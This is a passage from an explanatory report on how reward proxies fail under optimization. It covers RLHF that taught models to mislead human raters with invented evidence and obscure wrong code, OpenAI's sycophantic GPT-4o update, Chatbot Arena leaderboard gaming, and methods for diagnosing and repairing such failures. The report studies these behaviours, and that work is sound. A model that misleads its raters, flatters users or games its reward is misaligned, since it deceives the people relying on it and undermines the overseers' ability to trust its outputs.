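Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. The researchers measured this acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

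The first number in each pair measures initial validity, which was poor. On QuALITY, people were wrong about two times in five before any RLHF, compared with half the time if they had guessed. The change from the first number to the second is the effect of optimization. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time. The time limits and payments stayed the same, and raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). Most raters also made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Training had changed the kind of wrong answer that raters had to judge.

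The answers suggest how this happened. The original model often contradicted itself, for example by defending one option and then the other. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics that were not in the passage. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case, a wrong program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to see.

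As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model on actual correctness. Correctness rose, and the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers increased far less than under the imitation rewards. The decline in the raters' validity was therefore not a side effect of reinforcement learning in general. But the experiment has only two points in time, so it can't show whether approval was a useful guide early in training and failed later. A full overoptimization curve would show this.

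### A dispute about the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that faults in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. The reward models for QuALITY never saw the passage, so they could not tell whether an argument was true. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can do little except guess and sound convincing. When the critics reran the training, their policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. On APPS, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

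The critics then repaired the QuALITY setup that used the general reward model. They supplied full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of proxy reward rising while correctness fell did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

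The original team replied that it had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward models to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. It also pointed out that shortened inputs are common in RLHF software and that nobody had rewarded the model for deceiving people. The critics had already objected that judges in the earlier studies behind this design had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

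The critique gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would often have this effect. A developer who gave the policy and the reward model the full text might well get more correct answers rather than more convincing wrong ones. The critique casts much less doubt on the measurements of the raters, because the critics did not repeat the human study and tested only one of the three settings. The raters in the original study had the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after the policy was trained, so their approval became a worse guide to correctness, whatever pushed the policy toward persuasion.

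### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial product provides a less controlled example. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company published two accounts of what went wrong.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

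An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can together favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply one point below a candid one, and user feedback scores it one point above. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4. After a change that cuts the main signal's weight to 57.5%, flattery still lowers the reward by 0.15. After a second change of the same size cuts the weight to 45%, flattery raises the reward by 0.1. Training then pushes toward flattery, although the scores from both signals are the same as before.

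Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked generally good. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for sycophancy. The company gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

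By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B test results are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to base training more on users' long-term satisfaction.

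### Two explanations for the same incident

OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable replies, so user approval may have favored flattery before any model was trained on it. If it did, the thumbs signal was already partly invalid, and training amplified the fault, as in the calculation with a 55% preference.

Alternatively, approval may have been a reasonable guide until OpenAI trained on it. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal was useful for judging the replies that earlier versions produced. If those versions seldom flattered people heavily, the feedback would have contained few reactions to heavy flattery. Training could then have pushed the model toward replies that users rewarded but the old data barely covered.

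The company's own records could decide between these explanations.

| Record | If approval favored flattery from the start | If approval failed only under training |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs for equally accurate flattering and candid replies from the earlier version | Flattering replies do better | Candid replies do as well or better |
| The same comparison for the updated version | Flattering replies do better | Flattering replies do better |
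| Rewards from the thumbs signal for the earlier version's replies to mistaken users | Agreement scores higher on average | Agreement scores higher only among a few top replies, if at all |

The evidence in the second row can't distinguish between the explanations, but it is the only kind an outsider could have gathered after the release. The other two rows require data from before the update, with labels for accuracy and flattery that don't come from the users' approval.

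OpenAI would also need training runs with and without the thumbs signal, at several weights. If sycophancy rose just as much when OpenAI reduced the main signal without adding the thumbs signal, the balance of rewards would be the main cause. According to the second account, the company often tests adjustments separately before combining them, so some of these runs may exist.

Memory complicates the comparison because it can increase sycophancy without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A fair test would therefore keep memory the same in every run.

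OpenAI published none of these figures. Its accounts are slight evidence that the fault existed from the start, because a main signal that held sycophancy in check must have been counteracting an existing tendency toward it. But that tendency could have come from another part of the training. The human preference data doesn't settle the question either, because the preference for agreement ranged from strong to negative depending on the dataset and the claim.

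### Checks that share the bias

The A/B test could not have exposed the problem under either explanation, because its measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were also part of the training reward. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will become more flattering and score better in the test. The favorable result showed that the model had learned to earn better ratings, as it was trained to do.

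A gold model that shares errors with its proxy has the same weakness, and two lines of algebra show why. Let T be the true quality of an answer, and let S be a bias that the proxy P and the check G have in common. Each also has an error of its own:

P = T + S + e  
G = T + S + f.

Then P − G = e − f. The shared bias S cancels, so the gap between proxy and check stays the same however large S becomes. If training lowers true quality by 0.5 and raises S by 1, both scores rise by 0.5, and the plot appears to show an improvement.

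Adding more raters doesn't remove a shared bias, and it can make the result worse. In the task-specific QuALITY setting, one rater accepts 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and raters judged independently, a majority vote of five raters would accept about 33% before RLHF and about 77% after. Under the same assumptions, two raters would agree with each other about these wrong answers slightly more often after training, 55% of the time instead of 52%, so a developer who monitored only agreement between raters would see a small improvement.

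Replacing people with AI judges changes the bias but doesn't necessarily reduce it. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which might not inherit raters' preferences. But in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges picked the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Written rules against sycophancy may not be enough to prevent it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, an AI model that the researchers had guided with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model learned to reward it. Adding an explicit penalty on sycophancy greatly reduced the effect of users' stated opinions on the reward model's ratings. The researchers could see and correct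 the fault because this reward model scored sycophancy as a separate item.

Grading instructions can even introduce a bias toward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead an AI judge to favor sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points more common when the instructions emphasized the values. The effect is modest, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions, but a well-meaning developer could easily write such instructions.

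A useful check on human approval needs sources of error that differ from the raters' own. Wen and colleagues could detect the change in their raters because the answer keys and program tests existed before either version of the model, so nothing the policy wrote could influence those keys or tests. OpenAI's expert testers were a partly independent check, since they judged the model against the company's written principles as well as by how much they liked it. But they were still people reading fluent, agreeable text, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers can be misled in the same way as the raters in their study.

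## Human votes as a leaderboard: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. The research organization LMSYS opened it in 2023, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Like ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, it relies on human approval, but on Arena many companies compete for that approval. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, so the company has a financial interest in defending its rankings.

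### From votes to scores

A visitor writes a prompt and sees two answers, labeled A and B, from models the site chooses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. This keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Because visitors write the prompts, there is also no fixed list of questions to leak.

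Simply counting wins would favor models that faced weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score ξ. The chance that model i beats model j is

1 / (1 + e^(ξⱼ − ξᵢ)),

and the site uses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. It then rescales them like chess ratings, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 12-point lead to about 52%.

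Scoring each model with a single number is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that this simplification fails for similar models, and that the votes aren't enough to tell whether the cause is differences between voters or the similarity itself.

People also disagree about what the scores measure. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a similar site backed by the French government, points out that such rankings measure preference and don't directly measure accuracy or technical ability. Yet many people read Chatbot Arena as a ranking of AI systems by capability. The votes can be a valid proxy for preference but a poor one for capability.

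The evidence that users' votes track preference is fairly good. Chiang and colleagues found that votes agreed well with expert raters. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site where people compare AI-written programs by running them. Two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons again without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the users 80.4% and 86.0% of the time and with each other 83.2% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. The users' votes were about as reliable as another expert's opinion. But running a program can expose mistakes that a reader would miss, so users and experts may agree less often on long factual answers.

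### How much of a score is style

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much of each model's score came from presentation. The method, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation for differences in answer length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the term is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

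which LMSYS then normalizes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference between 20 and 40 tokens count for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. The calculation estimates a coefficient for each style feature along with the models' scores, so each score describes how the model would do if the two answers had the same style.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalized features are in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal answer, an advantage of about 43 rating points. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

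The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed. Several models shared sixth place.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

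These changes are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model, but they don't prove that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. As LMSYS acknowledges, longer answers may really be better, for example when they explain their reasoning step by step, and style control would then wrongly remove some of their advantage. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials to address this. *What Wins a Vote?* leaves open whether adjusted rankings come closer to independent measures of capability.

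Style control also corrects only for the features on its list. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons in May 2026. Arena found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, and it added a term for each bias. None of these terms corrects for the preference for agreeable answers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena voters.

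### Publishing the best of several variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined how developers used the site, drawing on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models, as the paper discloses. They found that developers could test unreleased variants under anonymous labels and withhold the scores of those they dropped. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs.

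The highest of several measured scores tends to overstate the variant's true score, even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,300. Each measured score differs from 1,300 by chance because only a limited number of people vote on each variant. The highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, the same figure as for choosing the best of ten answers.

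If a variant faces evenly matched opponents with known scores and there are no ties, N votes give a standard error of 2/√N in ξ, or about 347/√N points on the site's scale. With 2,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 7.8 points, so the published score is about 1.54 × 7.8 ≈ 12 points too high, even though all ten variants are equally good.

Scoring the chosen variant on new votes alone removes this error. The chance errors in the new votes are independent of those that made the variant win, so its new score averages 1,300. If the site instead combines the 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about 6 of the 12 extra points remain. With 6,000 new votes, about 3 remain.

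Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The published margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so chance could easily produce this gap and change a model's rank. The gap doesn't show that the site scored either copy incorrectly. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap of about 2.2 standard errors probably includes some real difference, although the researchers were illustrating the extremes.

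They also simulated testing more variants. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than with no private testing. (The paper's summary still gives about 100 points from ten variants.) Since the best of 20 draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, a 50-point gain implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If voting noise had a standard deviation of 7.8 points, about 46 of the 50 points would remain in a fresh round of votes, because the chosen variant really would be more popular.

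In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the site, objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates that choosing among 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds only about 11 points, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive. The standard error formula gives about 14 points, so the estimate is reasonable for luck alone. But it leaves out the gain from choosing a variant that voters actually prefer, which LMArena considers legitimate.

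### Training on what voters like

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that open models took part in 40.9% of comparisons. Adding the 8.9% for fully open-source models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

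Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of Chatbot Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

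| Arena data in the training mix | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while knowledge stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show how much a model's score on the site would rise.

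Another problem with the researchers' conclusion is that MMLU doesn't measure how well a model answers open questions, so a model could really get better at conversation while its MMLU score stays flat. A better audit would use new prompts from people who don't visit the site, and graders who check whether the answers are correct.

A new round of votes would remove a gain that came from luck in the first round, but not a gain from this kind of training. If a developer trains a model to write longer answers because voters like them, new voters will probably like them too.

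### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, near the top of the ranking. The downloadable version was different. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference."

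LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It also reported that LMArena planned to test the standard version too.

Luck in choosing among variants would have added little to the experimental version's score. The best of 27 equally good variants, with 2,000 votes each, would score only about 16 points too high. The customization could have added more, but one can't tell from a single score how much of it came from style. Comparing the two versions' style-controlled scores would help estimate that. Someone would also have to check the answers independently to find out whether the customized version was more or less accurate than the downloadable one.

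Part of the problem was simpler than either kind of proxy failure. The leaderboard measured the experimental version, but people downloaded a different one, so even a perfect measurement would have misled them.

### A dispute about the target, and new rules

LMArena rejected most of the criticism. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it also argued that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing."

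That argument is sound if the target is what visitors prefer, because a model trained to please them is then succeeding at the task. If the target is accuracy or general capability, the same training can raise a model's score without making it more accurate or capable. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether the leaderboard had failed even if they accepted all the same numbers.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. In September 2025, it began marking a model's score as preliminary if the votes came from anonymous testing before release, until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the Maverick problem by requiring developers who want a score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Arena removes the model if it isn't. Arena also keeps a public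 list of the models it has retired.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. A later version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants, withdraw them and receive the scores privately. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models. The preliminary label therefore addresses luck, but it doesn't stop developers from training models on voters' tastes.

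Arena has at least once discarded old votes instead of adding new ones to them. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. Arena gave no reason in its changelog, but discarding the earlier votes would remove a selection error completely.

### Taking one score apart

An invented example shows which reasons for a score gain each test can separate. Suppose a new model's first published score is 80 points above its predecessor's, for the reasons in the table, and style control works perfectly.

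| Source of the gain | First score | After fresh votes | After fresh votes and style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in choosing the best variant | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer, more formatted answers | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Flattery and other tastes | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| More accurate answers | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 68 | 43 |

The first drop, from 80 to 68 points, is the error from selection, and the second, from 68 to 43, is the effect of the measured style features. Neither test can divide the remaining 43 points between flattery and accuracy, because both rely on the same voters. Separating the two requires graders who know the right answers.

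Style control also doesn't show whether the 25 points for length and formatting came from optimization pressure. Voters may always have favored long answers, which would be a fault of initial validity, and developers may only later have learned to exploit it. Researchers could investigate this by estimating the style coefficients from votes on early models and then measuring how much newer models' answers have changed. If the coefficient for length stayed at 0.249 while one developer's answers became a standard deviation longer than its rivals', the developer would gain about 43 points with no change in voters' tastes. If the coefficient changed, the voters or their prompts would have changed. The prompts did change over time, as Singh and colleagues found that the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

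## What each diagnostic method assumes, and which repair follows

Every diagnostic method misses some problems, and which ones it misses depends on what it assumes. For example, collecting new votes does not remove the effect of flattery from a model's Arena score.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Main assumption | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out gold labels | Does the proxy track the target on ordinary outputs? | Trusted labels for a sample of ordinary outputs | Outputs in use will resemble the sample | The sample misses rare errors with very high scores |
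| Overoptimization curve | At what pressure does the target stop improving? | Gold scores at many levels of pressure | The gold standard stays accurate as outputs change | Errors that the proxy and gold standard share leave no gap |
| Audit test | Did preparation inflate scores on the old test? | A fresh test, and subjects who could not have prepared for the old one | Any extra difficulty affects all subjects equally | A faithful copy repeats the old test's faults |
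| Expert audit of items | Does each item measure the intended skill? | Experts with time, and items not chosen for being failures | Experts can spot a bad item by inspecting it | Auditing only failures overstates unfair tests and misses lenient ones |
| Distribution-shift test | Does the proxy work on new kinds of input? | Labeled inputs of a new kind | The tested shift resembles the one in use | Passing says little about outputs picked for high scores |
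| Random-error comparison grader | Does the pattern of errors matter as well as their number? | Correct labels for every output, and repeated training runs | The two graders differ only in their pattern of errors | Equal accuracy can hide different rates of misses and false alarms |
| Fresh labels on optimized outputs | Does the proxy still track the target where optimization has led? | New labels after selection or training | Labelers judge optimized outputs as well as ordinary ones | Persuasive errors fool the labelers too |

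A developer can use held-out labels, expert audits and distribution-shift tests to reject a weak proxy before optimizing anything, but none of these three methods applies optimization pressure. All seven methods rely on a judgment that the developer trusts more than the proxy. Researchers who lack such a judgment sometimes compare proxies with one another instead.

### Correlations between benchmarks

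Cronbach and Meehl suggested validating a test by looking at which other measures it correlates with, and the same reasoning applies to benchmarks. Benchmarks have convergent validity if those testing the same skill rank models similarly, and discriminant validity if those testing different skills rank them less similarly.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by concept (such as reasoning or bias), and correlated the model rankings. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks, so the two labels may describe a single ability. Safety benchmarks often did not agree even within a concept, with correlations near zero or negative among bias benchmarks and among refusal benchmarks.

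BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, shows how this can expose a mislabeled benchmark. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

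The correlations are hard to interpret without further assumptions. Weak correlations don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, since a concept like bias may have several unrelated parts. Strong correlations may reflect a shared scoring format, which predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. They may also reflect model size. If two otherwise unrelated skills each correlate 0.9 with size, they correlate 0.81 with each other. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard factor models, which look for a few abilities behind many scores, often recover little more than size. Kearns's alternative, which includes size explicitly, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than existing models based on scaling laws. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026)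 argues that researchers first need a theory of which abilities should go together.

Correlations between benchmarks also can't separate the two failures. Developers may already have tuned their models to some of these benchmarks, so a weak correlation could mean that a benchmark never measured bias or that it stopped measuring bias after the tuning.

### Disagreement between reward models

When several reward models score the same answer, their disagreement might serve as a warning that the scores are unreliable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain when this works. Suppose J reward models use the same scale, their errors each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. Then

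- the error of their average score has variance σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J
- their expected disagreement, the variance of their scores around that average, is σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

With four models and σ² = 1, a correlation of 0.1 gives an error variance of 0.325 and a disagreement of 0.675. A correlation of 0.9 gives an error variance of 0.925 and a disagreement of 0.075. The group that agrees more has nearly three times the error variance because its members make the same mistakes.

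Correlations in real ensembles are high. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a different kind of automated judge that returns only probabilities. On graded scales, the two kinds agreed with each other more than with human labels.

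Measures can also agree with one another but differ from another method in what they measure. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that language models' sentiment scores correlated 0.85 with one another, but their average correlated only 0.29 with a traditional measure based on word lists. The language models' scores may well be more accurate, since word lists are crude, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are.

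### Tracking the correlation during training

If gold labels are easy to obtain, a developer can record them throughout training without using them as a reward. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did this with yes-or-no legal questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on a proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and tracked the correlation between proxy and correctness over a moving window of recent answers. The average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. This pattern fits a proxy that was invalid from the start better than one that broke under optimization, although Sahoo and Shenk present it as a case of Goodhart's law.

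Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving a verdict. The proxy rewarded length, so answers grew to the 256-token limit and were cut off before the line where the verdict belonged. The gold score gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no verdict, so the published percentages imply that its average fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035. How much a tracked correlation reveals therefore depends on the gold score used to compute it.

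A falling correlation can also be a false alarm. Grader A's scores correlate 0.71 with quality across ordinary answers but only about 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%. An extra point of score still goes with half a point more quality, and the correlation drops because scores vary less within that top group. The same thing can happen as training makes a policy's answers more alike, so developers should track the slope of quality on score as well as the correlation.

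*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares each prompt's scores between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model during training. It counts a prompt as reward hacking if the proxy score rises while a language-model judge's score falls. In 3 of 12 settings, individual prompts showed this pattern although the averages did not. But chance could explain much of this. In the most aggressive setting, 120 comparisons had a clear change in both scores. Both rose in 26, both fell in 27, only the proxy rose in 37, and only the judge's score rose in 30. Unrelated random movements would give about 30 of each. Comparing two batches of answers from the same checkpoint would show how many prompts this method counts as reward hacking when the model hasn't changed.

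### An order of testing

These methods work best in sequence, with cheap checks first. Suppose a developer has a reward model for chat answers and 400 test prompts.

**1. Measuring agreement on ordinary outputs.** The developer should compare answers to the same prompt, because a proxy can correlate well with quality overall just by scoring answers to easy prompts higher. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a judge whose scores correlated 0.47 with reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Using this judge to choose the best of four answers captured 21% of the improvement possible with perfect choices. If scores and quality followed bell curves, the share would be 27%, the same as the within-prompt correlation. Ties probably explain some of the difference, since the judge gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons.

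**2. Best-of-n applies mild pressure.** The developer draws 64 answers per prompt, scores them all with the proxy, and picks the highest-scoring answer from the first one, the first four, the first 16 and all 64. This requires no training.

**3. Labeling the selected outputs.** Labelers judge the selected outputs without knowing how many answers each one beat. This takes at most 1,600 labels. With 400 labels at each level, a change in average quality of about 0.14 standard deviations would be distinguishable from chance.

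**4. Comparison with outputs that shifted for unrelated reasons.** These could be another model's answers to the same prompts, as long as nobody selected them for high proxy scores. If the proxy is just as unreliable on those answers, it generalizes poorly and the problem isn't specific to selection.

**5. Repeating the test at the pressure intended in use.** A developer who plans to train on the proxy has to label answers from a training run, because best-of-n results don't reliably carry over to training. It is especially informative to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's answers that have the same scores on the same prompts. If the trained policy's answers are worse, training has changed the kind of answer that earns those scores. Best-of-n can't cause this change because it only picks from the starting policy's answers, so the average quality of answers with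 a given score stays the same.

The results usually fit one of these patterns.

| Agreement on ordinary outputs | Gold score as pressure rises | Agreement on unrelated shifted outputs | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Flat | Weak | Weak initial validity |
| Good | Rises, then falls | Good | Breakdown under pressure |
| Good | Rises less than expected, or falls | Weak | General distribution shift |
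| Moderate | Rises a little, then falls | Varies | Both failures |
| Good | Rises up to the intended pressure | Good | Usable at that pressure |

### When both failures are present

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious part. Optimization favors answers with a high total, so its effect on true quality depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality. The paper gives an example in which a reward looks predictive in training, but optimizing it lowers true quality.

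A hypothetical Grader C shows how this affects which repair to choose. It has both Grader A's noise and Grader B's rare errors, so one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. The table shows the average quality of the chosen answer.

| Answers drawn | Grader C | After removing the noise | After removing the rare errors | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
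| 100 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | −1.05 | −0.70 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Removing the noise is the only worthwhile repair at ten draws, but at 1,000 draws, removing the rare errors matters almost ten times as much as removing the noise. The developer therefore needs to know the intended optimization pressure before choosing what to fix first.

### When no gold label exists

Without an outside measure of quality, no analysis of the proxies' scores can finish the diagnosis. Suppose every reward model in an ensemble overrates flattering answers by one point. The scores would be identical if flattering answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds for any error that all the models share.

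They also show that one could estimate the typical size of the shared errors from two outside measures, if those measures' errors were independent of each other and of the ensemble's. That condition is hard to meet. Their two outside judges, from different model families, correlated 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where gold labels are hardest to get.

The developer can still run partial checks. Padding an answer with empty sentences shouldn't raise its score, and inserting a known error should lower it. On tasks with checkable answers, the developer can also compare scores with correctness, although a proxy that works on those tasks may fail on others. A bad proxy can pass all these checks, so light optimization is the safer choice.

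### Repairs for weak validity

Better labels help when the proxy learned from noisy ones. They don't help if the new labels share the old ones' bias.

Sometimes the better repair is to redefine the target. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define precisely what they are measuring, list what they leave out, and measure the parts of a compound ability separately. A narrower definition can turn a bad proxy for a broad ability into a good proxy for a narrower one, but the score then supports fewer conclusions.

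A new instrument is necessary when the measuring procedure is at fault. For example, Bean and colleagues note that exams designed for students without calculators use convenient numbers, so scores on them don't predict how a model handles larger ones. The change can be small, however. When Landesberg had a judge compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately, the judge captured 61.2% of the possible gain, up from 21.1%.

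### Stopping early

For a proxy that breaks only under optimization pressure, the simplest repair is to stop optimizing before it breaks. A developer with gold labels can look for the point where the gold score peaks and stop there. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that needs no gold labels during training, only a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

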